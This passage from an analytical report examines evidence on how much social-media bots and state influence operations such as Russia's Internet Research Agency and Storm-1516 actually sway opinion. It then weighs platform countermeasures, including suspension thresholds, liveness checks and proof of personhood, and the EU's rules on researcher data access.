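Ordinary political content far outnumbered the Russian posts. In the last month of the election campaign, the average participant's feed contained about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Most strong Republicans presumably supported Donald Trump already, so the Russian posts could win him few new votes among their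 main audience.

The researchers then compared each person's views in April and October on eight issues, such as building a wall on the Mexican border, and on how far apart the two candidates were. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart. Exposure also did not predict who switched between Trump and Hillary Clinton.

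Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. The survey ran in October and November 2017. Twitter gave the researchers the identities of 4,256 accounts run by the agency. The researchers counted people as having interacted with one of these accounts if they had followed it, liked or reposted its tweets, or followed someone who had mentioned it.

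The study measured six outcomes, two each on feelings about the other party, ideology, and the political accounts people followed. None changed significantly among people who interacted with a Russian account for the first time between the surveys. The study also found no evidence for the theory that watching a friend argue with a fake member of the other party makes people dislike that party more. Among people who had interacted with the Russian accounts, these interactions made up only 0.1% of their likes, mentions and reposts.

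Not all the findings are null. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes a working paper in which Twitter users changed how often they tweeted, and the sentiment of their tweets, after the agency's bots contacted them. The working paper reports this as a correlation, and people can change how they tweet without changing what they believe.

### What the null results can rule out

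A study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. Bail and colleagues left out everyone who had interacted with the accounts before the first survey, so they compared only 44 people with 1,106 others. A simple comparison of groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, that difference would be 13 points, a very large change in a month.

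The researchers also tried a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018, using a single question about ideology. This raised the number of people who had interacted with the accounts to 213. By the same calculation, they could detect a difference as small as about 0.21 standard deviations, or 6 points. They still detected no effect, even among the 67 people who had interacted at least three times.

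Eady and colleagues ruled out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of their 18 measures of opinion. They also cite a large field experiment in which targeted issue advertisements moved opinions by only about 0.01 standard deviations. The null results therefore make large effects unlikely but can't exclude an effect as small as that of ordinary political advertising. There is also little reason to think that foreign operators would persuade Americans better than professional campaigners do.

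Eady and colleagues used their model to predict how people would have voted if nobody had seen a Russian post. The estimated effect was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. They compare this with Trump's winning margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin.

That comparison is rough. Each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so if 0.78% of voters switched, the margin would move by 1.56 points. But everyone in the study used Twitter, and only about 21% of American adults did. Across the whole electorate, the change would be about 0.33 points, less than half the Wisconsin margin. To win, Clinton needed Wisconsin or a state she lost by more. Even at the top of the range, direct exposure on Twitter probably did not decide the election.

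The comparison also assumes that exposure explains any difference between people who saw many Russian posts and people who saw few. Comparing people with their earlier selves removes the influence of fixed traits, such as age, but other differences can remain. If the Russian posts mostly reached people whose support for Trump was already weakening, that decline could have hidden a real effect. The study covers neither Facebook nor the hacking of Democratic emails.

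Experiments often find larger effects than this, partly because all the participants read the material. Someone who scrolls past four Russian posts among 140 others may not read any of them. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* cites experiments by Thorson on "belief echoes", in which a false claim continued to affect people's attitudes after they accepted that it was false.

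### Getting an invented story into the conversation

A campaign can also try to change the subject. Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’* describes how Russian influencers made up a story that Ukraine's first lady had spent $1 million on Cartier jewellery, and how the story then appeared on news sites in Nigeria and other African countries. Narrative laundering means spreading a false story while hiding where it came from, so that readers take it for ordinary news.

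Researchers call the network behind this and similar stories Storm-1516. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), the network has links to Russian military intelligence, and its members are thought to include former employees of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Internet Research Agency. JD Vance, the US vice president, repeated one of its stories.

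In a 2026 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, *Measuring the Impact of State-Sponsored Narrative Laundering*, Patrick Warren, Darren Linvill and colleagues at Clemson measured how much attention such stories get. Warren and Linvill explained their method to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. The researchers studied 11 invented stories, released over about a year and a half, about extravagant purchases by President Volodymyr Zelenskyy or his wife, including a yacht, a villa in Egypt and a Bugatti.

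The method identifies each story by a keyword that rarely appeared alongside Zelenskyy's name before the story spread. Hardly anybody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier in the same post before the jewellery story, and it is difficult to discuss the story without using the word "Cartier". The researchers therefore needed only two numbers for each period: how many posts on X mentioned Zelenskyy, and how many of those also contained the keyword. Commercial monitoring tools can supply these counts without the text of every post, which matters because few researchers can now afford X's data. The team also read a large sample of posts in full to check that the keywords picked out posts about the stories.

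Suppose 200,000 posts mention Zelenskyy in the week after the yacht story appears, and 16,000 of them (8%) also mention a yacht. If an earlier week also had 200,000 posts about him and only 100 (0.05%) mentioned a yacht, nearly all of the 8% must be due to the story.

On average, the 11 stories did make up about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after they appeared. That is a large share for made-up stories, especially as he was leading a country at war. The figure is more trustworthy than most estimates of bots' influence because it doesn't depend on a bot detector.

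A keyword count includes posts that debunk or mock the story, so it measures attention, not belief. It also counts posts rather than views and covers only one platform. The researchers chose well-documented stories, and a story that nobody noticed is less likely to be documented, so the average for everything Storm-1516 has invented could be much lower than 8%.

Automation seems to have played a small part in this success. Linvill says that the campaign mostly introduced its stories through influencers, much as marketing companies do, and that real people then repeated them without knowing where they came from. Linvill and Warren (2023) had already noted in *Infektion's Evolution* that the campaign, unlike the Internet Research Agency's, did not depend mainly on fake personas. A bot detector would correctly classify the influencers as human and so miss the campaign. A coordination detector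 might do better if the same influencers promoted one story after another, but it would have to distinguish them from influencers who merely share an audience and a political outlook.

### Making a view look more popular than it is

Linvill suggests that a campaign can influence policymakers who mistake its stories for what the public believes. Bots are better suited to creating this false impression than to persuading people, because they can post a lot without writing anything convincing.

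Suppose 1,000 people discuss a proposed law in one post each, with 400 in favour and 600 against. An operator adds 100 bots that each post five times in favour. Now 900 of the 1,500 posts, or 60%, support the law, although only 40% of the people do.

Bots are most likely to mislead people who judge public opinion by counting posts. A bot with no followers rarely appears in anyone's feed, so ordinary users might notice no difference. But a journalist who searches for the law's hashtag would see all 1,500 posts, and a summary of online opinion sent to a politician's assistant would include them. If the journalist's newspaper then reported that the public supported the law, the bots' message would reach a large audience.

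This mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence of how often it works. Bail and colleagues and Eady and colleagues asked people about their own views and their views of the parties and candidates, but didn't measure how common people thought an opinion was. The Clemson figure shows that invented stories can make up a substantial share of posts, but not that any official misjudged public opinion as a result.

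A bot campaign that can't persuade anyone might still affect behaviour by making people believe they are outnumbered. Those people may keep quiet, which would make the false majority look more real. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to see a discussion with or without the bots' posts, then asking them to estimate public opinion and say whether they would be willing to speak up.

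### The data-centre bots that almost nobody saw

In late August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts created by Chinese operators. X said that 200 of them had posted about American AI data centres in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". According to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026), the posts blamed data centres for rising electricity bills and strain on the grid. Some included AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich. At least two of the images had already appeared in a June report by OpenAI about users in China who had asked ChatGPT for ways to influence American opinion on the subject.

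Opposition to data centres was already growing in the United States, and some people blamed foreign propaganda for it. Anyone who wanted to dismiss the opponents could now point to an official announcement, which had 3.2 million views within days.

X did not name the accounts, so Linvill went looking for them. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes how Linvill noticed an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", in the screenshots that X had published. The hashtag refers to an auction in which a grid operator secures electricity supply for future years. He searched for it on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended accounts and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

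Linvill called the episode a "non-story" and told Business Insider that "no real humans" had seen the posts about data centres. His data don't quite establish that, because people can see a post without liking or reposting it. The 59 accounts are also fewer than a third of the 200 that X counted. If each posted at least twice, they wrote at least 118 posts, so the 90 posts with the hashtag can't be all of them. But a new account that disappears after two or three posts has almost no chance to gain followers, and even three posts from each of the 200 accounts would have made only 600. X's announcement almost certainly reached far more people than the bots did.

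X's detection also seems to have worked well in this case, catching the accounts almost immediately. The problem arose seven months later, when people used an announcement about 200 accounts in an argument about what millions of Americans thought.

The bots' message was not obviously false either. Several of their posts linked to local news coverage of the auction, where prices had reached the maximum allowed. TechSpot cites a Bloomberg analysis that found price rises of up to 267% in areas near data centres. A foreign operator may prefer to amplify a real grievance because they don't have to invent one, and the people who hold that grievance are still genuine even if bots repeat it.

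### When people take their opponents for bots

About six weeks later, a false story about bots spread on X. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Posts then claimed that accounts supporting Donald Trump, the German party AfD and the British party Reform UK had gone quiet because Russia had been running them from those data centres. Six of the most popular posts drew 6.3 million views in total.

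Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traces the claims to a chart unrelated to social media, which showed automated web traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. Most of that traffic comes from Yandex's search indexing program, which is a "bot" only in the older sense of the word.

Graphika, a company that maps online communities, then checked whether the accounts had gone quiet. AfD-related accounts published 40,365 posts on Sunday 11 October, 4% fewer than the 42,040 a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. None of the communities named in the posts had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. By then a Czech member of the European Parliament had shared an unsourced chart showing AfD activity falling by 56%, and the French newspaper Le Parisien had repeated the claim.

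Graphika's figures contradict the claim that the strikes silenced large numbers of accounts, which was the supposed proof that the supporters were fake. These communities could still contain Russian-run accounts, since operators may not need Yandex's servers.

People may be quick to believe such claims about the other side, since Wischnewski and colleagues found that people tend to take political opponents for bots. This bias could distort someone's impression of a debate. Suppose that 1,000 accounts split evenly over a policy, with 25 bots on each side. A supporter spots 20 of the opposing bots but also mistakes one in five of the 475 opposing people for bots, so they suspect 115 opposing accounts in total. On their own side, they spot five bots and suspect nobody else.

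The supporter has now dismissed 115 opponents as bots, although 95 of them are real people. That leaves 495 allies and 385 opponents, so the supporter sees a 56% majority in a debate that is actually tied. An exaggerated belief in bots, like bots themselves, can make a minority look like a majority.

Eady and colleagues similarly suggest that Russia's 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which encouraged doubts about whether the election was legitimate. This mistrust, they think, may also have made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. Their study measured neither effect, and Americans had plenty of domestic reasons to distrust elections. But if Eady and colleagues are right, overstating what bots can do would help the people who run them.

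### Can a campaign succeed without persuading anyone?

Linvill and Warren argue that an influence operation can have an effect if it changes what people discuss. Sceptics point mainly to low exposure. CREST's *Disinformation*, a British security research centre's summary of lessons from a year of elections, notes that Americans' direct exposure to influence operations is tiny and that there is little direct evidence of effects. It adds that if the operations work, they must do so in some way other than direct exposure. Studies of persuasion suggest that small, short-lived effects are possible on less prominent issues, and researchers have hardly studied operations in war zones.

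These positions are compatible because the exposure studies measured what happened to people with Russian posts in their feeds, while the Clemson study measured how much of a conversation an invented story took up. When Vance repeated a Storm-1516 story, his listeners could hear it without ever seeing a Russian account, an indirect route that an exposure study would miss.

The broader argument can become impossible to disprove, because a campaign that persuades no one can always be said to have succeeded by changing the conversation or spreading distrust. The claim is useful only when it is about a specific effect that researchers can measure. By Clemson's measure, the invented purchases succeeded and the data-centre bots failed, since a few hundred posts could hardly have affected a national debate. That measure does not show whether the conversation led to anything, such as a change in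 support for military aid to Ukraine.

AI makes it easier to confuse a campaign's output with its influence. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI had made influence campaigns faster and larger. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) gives the example of a former editor-in-chief of a Russian state outlet in Moldova who used the AI model Claude to mass-produce articles. DiResta accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but says that questions remain about whether they influence public opinion. The null results from 2016 and 2017 can't settle this, because they predate language models that can hold a persuasive conversation. However, few people see the posts, and better writing does not by itself change that.

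The 2026 US midterm elections provided plenty of evidence of foreign activity online. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), published shortly before the vote, cited people familiar with US intelligence who said that Russia had been the most aggressive online and that China and Iran were also active. Officials feared that these countries would use AI to plan large campaigns against the midterms, but it was not clear whether any of them were doing so yet.

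A Texas case shows how a campaign might reach voters without bots or a large following. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. According to Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the video had links to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods to users. Brandt argues that a chatbot can give a false story more credibility than any social media post could.

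That worry is reasonable, because people who ask a chatbot a question want an answer, while people scrolling through a feed may ignore most of what they see. But it is not yet evidence that the video changed votes. To estimate that effect, researchers would need to know how many Texans asked chatbots about Talarico, how many got the false answer and how many believed it. Neither counting posts on X nor using the best possible bot detector would provide those numbers.

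## What can be done when detection is unreliable?

Platforms can act on uncertain evidence if they keep the harshest measures for the clearest cases. Several milder measures, such as limits on how fast an account can post, don't require anyone to decide whether the account is a bot. The public has little evidence of how well any of these measures work, because platforms tend to publish how many accounts they removed but not how many of those belonged to people. European law now entitles researchers to some of the data they would need to check this, but they have received little of it so far.

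### How sure should a platform be before it acts?

A platform that acts against an account risks harming a person, and a platform that does nothing risks leaving a bot active. Let *p* be the probability that the account is a bot, *H* the harm of acting against a person and *B* the harm of leaving a bot alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *H*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *B*. Acting is the better choice when the second cost is larger, which rearranges to:

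*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If suspending a person is nine times as bad as leaving a bot active, the platform should suspend only accounts whose probability of being a bot is above 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If mildly limiting a person's reach does only as much harm as leaving a bot alone, the threshold for limiting reach is 0.5. An account with a 60% chance of being a bot should then lose some reach but stay on the platform.

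Xiong and colleagues describe the same trade-off without the formula, saying that missed cases let harm grow while false flags erode trust. These harms can't be measured in the same unit, so the platform has to judge how much weight to give each, even though most of the harm falls on others. If it wrongly suspends a shopkeeper, it loses one user among millions, but the shopkeeper may lose most of their customers.

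Mild measures also prevent less of the harm that real bots do. If the limit on reach prevents only a fifth of a bot's harm, the benefit of acting falls to *B* / 5, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.83. Weak evidence therefore justifies only measures that affect bots much more than people. For example, giving less weight to an account's likes defeats the purpose of a bot that exists to like posts, but a person would hardly notice it.

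Appeals lower *H*. If they cut the average harm of a wrongful suspension from 9 to 5, the threshold falls to 5 / 6, or 0.83. However, many people never appeal, and bot operators can appeal too. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires all but the smallest platforms to accept complaints for at least six months. It also forbids them to decide complaints by software alone. Platforms must give reasons for suspending an account or demoting a post, except for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so a person mistaken for a spammer may get no explanation.

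The formula requires a real probability, which a bot score usually isn't. Among the vaccine accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil checked by hand, only about 4% of those flagged were bots. Acting on evidence that weak makes sense only if wrongly acting against a person does less than 0.04 / 0.96, or 1/24, of the harm of leaving a bot alone. User reports might strengthen the evidence, but they added little in the one experiment that combined them with a well-trained detector.

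### What each measure needs and whom it burdens

| Measure | What the platform must know | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending accounts | That the account is a bot or breaks another rule | People suspended by mistake |
| Labelling accounts | That software runs the account | People labelled by mistake, and readers who trust unlabelled bots |
| Asking for a check | That the account is suspicious | Flagged people who can't or won't pass |
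| Limiting posting rates | How fast the account posts | Very active people |
| Giving less weight to engagement from new accounts | The account's age and history | New users |
| Showing where an account is based | The account's location | People who hide their location for safety |
| Verifying every user | That each user is a person | Everyone, especially people who need anonymity |

Platforms publicise suspension more than any other measure. X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) describes how X posted updates for 24 hours as the AI-written spam changed and the company responded.

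Readers can't tell from the total of 42,000 whether the campaign worked without also knowing how many of the accounts belonged to people, how many chatbots X missed, how many people had seen the replies and how quickly the operators returned with new accounts. In 2022, Twitter was suspending about 42,000 accounts every two hours, though many of those never posted, so the two totals aren't fully comparable. X's August 2026 count of 200,000 Chinese-run accounts is missing the same information.

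TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. They note that it is unclear whether the labels cover all the AI-generated video on the platform. The figure also counts videos rather than accounts, and an ordinary person can post an AI-generated video.

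A label can do harm if people misunderstand it. The European Commission concluded under the DSA that X's paid blue checkmark deceives users and exposes them to more scams, including impersonation (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Bot labels could similarly mislead readers, who may assume that every unlabeled account belongs to a person.

### Asking suspicious accounts to prove that a person is there

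Platforms can ask flagged accounts to pass a test instead of suspending them. In October 2026, X added a liveness check, which tests whether a person is present, for profiles it suspects of being bots (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). Reddit also asks for proof only when it suspects an account. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) criticises this because accounts that raise no suspicion never face a check. It puts the price of an upvote at 2 cents and estimates that about 40 cents' worth can lift a planted post into the range of posts that chatbots quote.

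Checking only suspicious accounts can be justified even when many of them belong to people. The detector in the earlier example flagged 450 bots and 475 people out of 10,000 accounts, so suspending them all would have affected more people than bots. Suppose the platform instead sends all 925 accounts a check that 80% of the bots and 10% of the people fail. If it removes only the accounts that fail, it will remove 360 bots and about 48 people, so 88% of the removed accounts will be bots.

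Checking all 10,000 accounts would remove 400 bots and 950 people, which is 40 more bots and about 900 more people than checking only the flagged accounts. These failure rates are invented, and X would have to publish the real ones before anyone could judge its check. Operators might also get a person to pass the check and then hand the account back to software, since a liveness check shows only that someone was present at the time.

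### Measures that don't need a verdict

Platforms can limit how often an account posts without deciding whether it is automated. A limit of 100 posts an hour would have stopped the busiest accounts in the 2025 study of TikTok, and hardly anyone who posts by hand would notice it.

Lower posting limits soon affect real people, and bot operators can get around them with more accounts. Suppose a campaign wants to publish 10,000 posts a day on X, where sellers charge about 10 cents to verify an account. With a daily limit of 1,000 posts per account, it needs ten accounts, which cost about $1 to verify. With a limit of 50, it needs 200 accounts, which still cost only about $20, and each day the limit would also block some people who post a lot. Rate limits therefore stop the crudest bots but do little against a network of many slow ones unless new accounts also become more expensive.

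Platforms can instead give less weight to engagement from new or unproven accounts when they rank posts. If likes from accounts under 90 days old counted for a tenth of the usual amount, 1,000 new bots would have the influence of 100 established users. Operators could buy older accounts, but these cost more. The rule would also disadvantage real newcomers, including people who join during a protest or a disaster and have something urgent to say. There is little direct evidence that it would reduce the spread of false stories.

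X has shown a country on account profiles since November 2025. Alliance4Europe's *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X* (2026) gives some idea of this feature's uses and limits. It describes accounts that amplified posts during the Dutch elections and then, before Hungary's April 2026 election, boosted posts favourable to Russia and to Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán. People in West Africa ran most of these accounts, and investigators traced at least 225 to Nigeria.

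A Hungarian voter who opened one of those profiles and saw the country would have had good reason to doubt the account. But the accounts were trying to influence X's recommendations by engaging with other people's posts. Voters would have seen the boosted posts in their feeds without looking at the profiles of the accounts that boosted them, so the country might have been more useful to X's ranking system than to readers. Location also doesn't show whether an account is automated. Emigrants follow politics at home, and people who use a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country, may appear to be somewhere they aren't.

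### Verifying that every user is a person

Proof of personhood is a way for someone to show a platform that they are a real person, and that they haven't already registered, without showing who they are. In one common design, the person's phone creates a secret code. An issuer, such as a government office, checks the person once and certifies the code without seeing it. When the person joins a platform, the phone combines the secret with the platform's name:

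identifier = *f*(secret, platform name)

The function *f* always gives the same result for the same inputs, so a platform can tell if someone tries to register twice. Another platform gets a different identifier, and nobody can work backwards from an identifier to the secret, so the two platforms can't match their users. The phone also sends a mathematical proof that an issuer certified the secret, which the platform can check without learning the secret.

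Limiting how many accounts each person can have works equally well whether or not bots write like people. It doesn't prevent automation, because someone can register an account and let software run it, or register one for pay. The main effect would be to make bot accounts more expensive. If an operator had to pay people $5 each to register, 1,000 accounts would cost $5,000, compared with about $100 for verification by text message.

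Simpler systems, in which users upload an identity document or scan their faces, create a record linking an account to a person. Governments can demand that record and criminals can steal it. The people most at risk include critics of authoritarian governments, employees who report wrongdoing and people hiding from violent partners. Some of them would stop posting, and their absence would be hard to measure. People without documents could be shut out altogether. Cryptography reduces the risk of exposure, but someone still has to decide who gets a certificate, and a government could refuse one to its opponents.

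When a platform makes every user take a check, the probability that a checked account is a bot is the base rate. If 5% of accounts are bots, then by the threshold formula a universal check is worthwhile only if its average burden on a person is less than 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19, of the harm it prevents per bot. A check that takes ten seconds and leaves no record could meet that condition, but one that ends anonymity is much less likely to.

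Platforms can limit the burden of identity checks by requiring them only for especially risky activities, such as buying advertisements. Advertisers already have to pay the platform, so most of them have less anonymity to lose than ordinary users.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The strictest DSA rules cover online platforms that at least 10% of the EU's population uses each month. The Commission added Reddit to this group in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These platforms must assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections and civic debate, and take steps to reduce them. Article 34 also requires them to consider whether inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service, including by bots, influences those risks.

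The Act sets no maximum number of bots and no acceptable error rate for detectors. A platform with many bots can comply if its assessment and countermeasures are reasonable, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if they aren't. The companies write their own assessments, and Scott and Jahangir point out that these don't address whether users are actually safe. Independent auditors review the assessments but have mostly checked only procedures, according to Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. They add that X received the only critical audit report in the first round and then switched auditors.

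In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million for breaching the rules on its paid checkmark, its public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. None of these breaches was a failure to control bots, but the last two make bots harder for outsiders to study. X is trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced that it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

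In a newer case, the European Commission preliminarily found on 3 December 2026 that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, which had been shown billions of times in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not put measures in place to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of these advertisements, often automatically. The risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. The Commission suggests that Meta verify its advertisers. Meta can still contest the findings, and a fine would require a final decision.

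### Laws that make bots identify themselves

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect, though they got a few extra months to comply for systems already on the market. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies.

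The first rule fits a chatbot that replies to people while posing as a person. It is a much poorer fit for a bot that only likes and reposts, and it doesn't cover paid trolls who type their own messages. The disclosure rule probably wouldn't cover an influencer who checks an AI-written message and posts it under their own name.

National authorities do most of the enforcing. The AI Act's rule was four months old in early December 2026, and the Commission took two years from opening its investigation of X to issuing the first fine, as Chan reported in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*. A lack of fines this early would therefore be weak evidence of whether the Act works.

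California's law is older and narrower. Since July 2019, it has banned using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, automated, so most cyborgs fall outside it. It applies only on sites with at least 10 million monthly visitors in the United States, and it puts no duty on the platforms.

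The requirement about sales and votes also excludes a lot of activity. For example, California's law would probably not have applied to the Chinese-run accounts that complained about data centres and electricity bills, even if they had reached Californians, because they were not selling anything and their posts in January were not obviously about an election. The law does not seem to have led to any prominent case.

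Both laws mainly work on operators who are willing to obey them. To enforce either against anyone else, the authorities must show that software runs the account and then find out who controls it. The American authorities did both with the Russian bot farm, but they had search warrants, and an uncertain bot score would hardly be enough to convict anyone.

### Can outsiders check what platforms claim?

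Since Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, researchers who want to study X independently have had to pay, apply for access or scrape the site (collect its pages automatically). Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) was supposed to give them a better route. Under it, researchers request publicly visible data from the platform and internal data through national regulators.

X handled requests for public data badly. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that X had no process for assessing applications for five months after the rule took effect, and granted none in that time. X mentioned only three employees working on the requests, all part-time. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. Researchers whose applications were accepted received the same access that X sold to anyone for $5,000 a month.

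The Commission rejected several of X's reasons for refusing researchers access to public data. Researchers don't need to live in the EU or belong to an institution to get it. They can study how people misuse a platform as well as how the platform works, which matters for research on bots. The Commission also found that X could not use its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data.

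In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan to fix these problems. According to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will provide data free of charge, process applications faster and drop the contractual ban on scraping for eligible researchers. X has until January 2027 to do this. The board of national regulators considered the plan as a whole insufficient. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X has promised to lift only the contractual ban on scraping, so it could still block researchers by technical means.

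Researchers have also gone to court for data. According to Hausfeld's *Data access under the DSA*, Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation, asked X for data to look for foreign interference and bot networks around Hungary's 2026 election, and X refused. On 17 February 2026, Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to provide access through its API until the end of June, with no limit on the amount of data. The organisation had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue, so this time it set X strict deadlines.

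*How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the ruling is important because it treats access as a right that researchers can enforce themselves, without waiting for the Commission. The ruling also lets them sue where they work instead of in Ireland, where X has its European base and lawsuits are expensive. However, other German courts don't have to follow the ruling, and an organisation with no lawyers would struggle to bring a similar case in the few weeks before an election.

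The data from a platform's research API can be incomplete. During the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, Bekavac and Palmieri used their own accounts to record the posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended, then requested the same posts through the companies' research tools. Instagram's tool left out 49.35% of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. TikTok's tool provided only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a user's browser. The missing information included moderation labels and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach.

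These gaps are particularly bad for research on bots. The fox8 accounts had an average of 74 followers, so a similar botnet on Instagram would probably fall below the follower minimum. When a platform removes a bot's posts, researchers lose the evidence they need to judge whether the removal was right. They could see the accounts the platform left alone but few of the ones it acted on.

Platforms' internal data could fill many of these gaps. Login records can show whether one operator controls a hundred accounts, which would give researchers much better labels than a volunteer's quick look at a profile. In July 2025, the European Commission adopted rules for giving vetted researchers access to platform data, and they took effect that October. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*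 (2026). The next day, a Commission official said in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had yet obtained any data.

Most researchers' applications for data will depend on Ireland's regulator, because most of the largest platforms have their European headquarters there. Matheson, an Irish law firm, reported in 2026 that the regulator had not yet used its power to request data for a researcher and had reportedly rejected one application.
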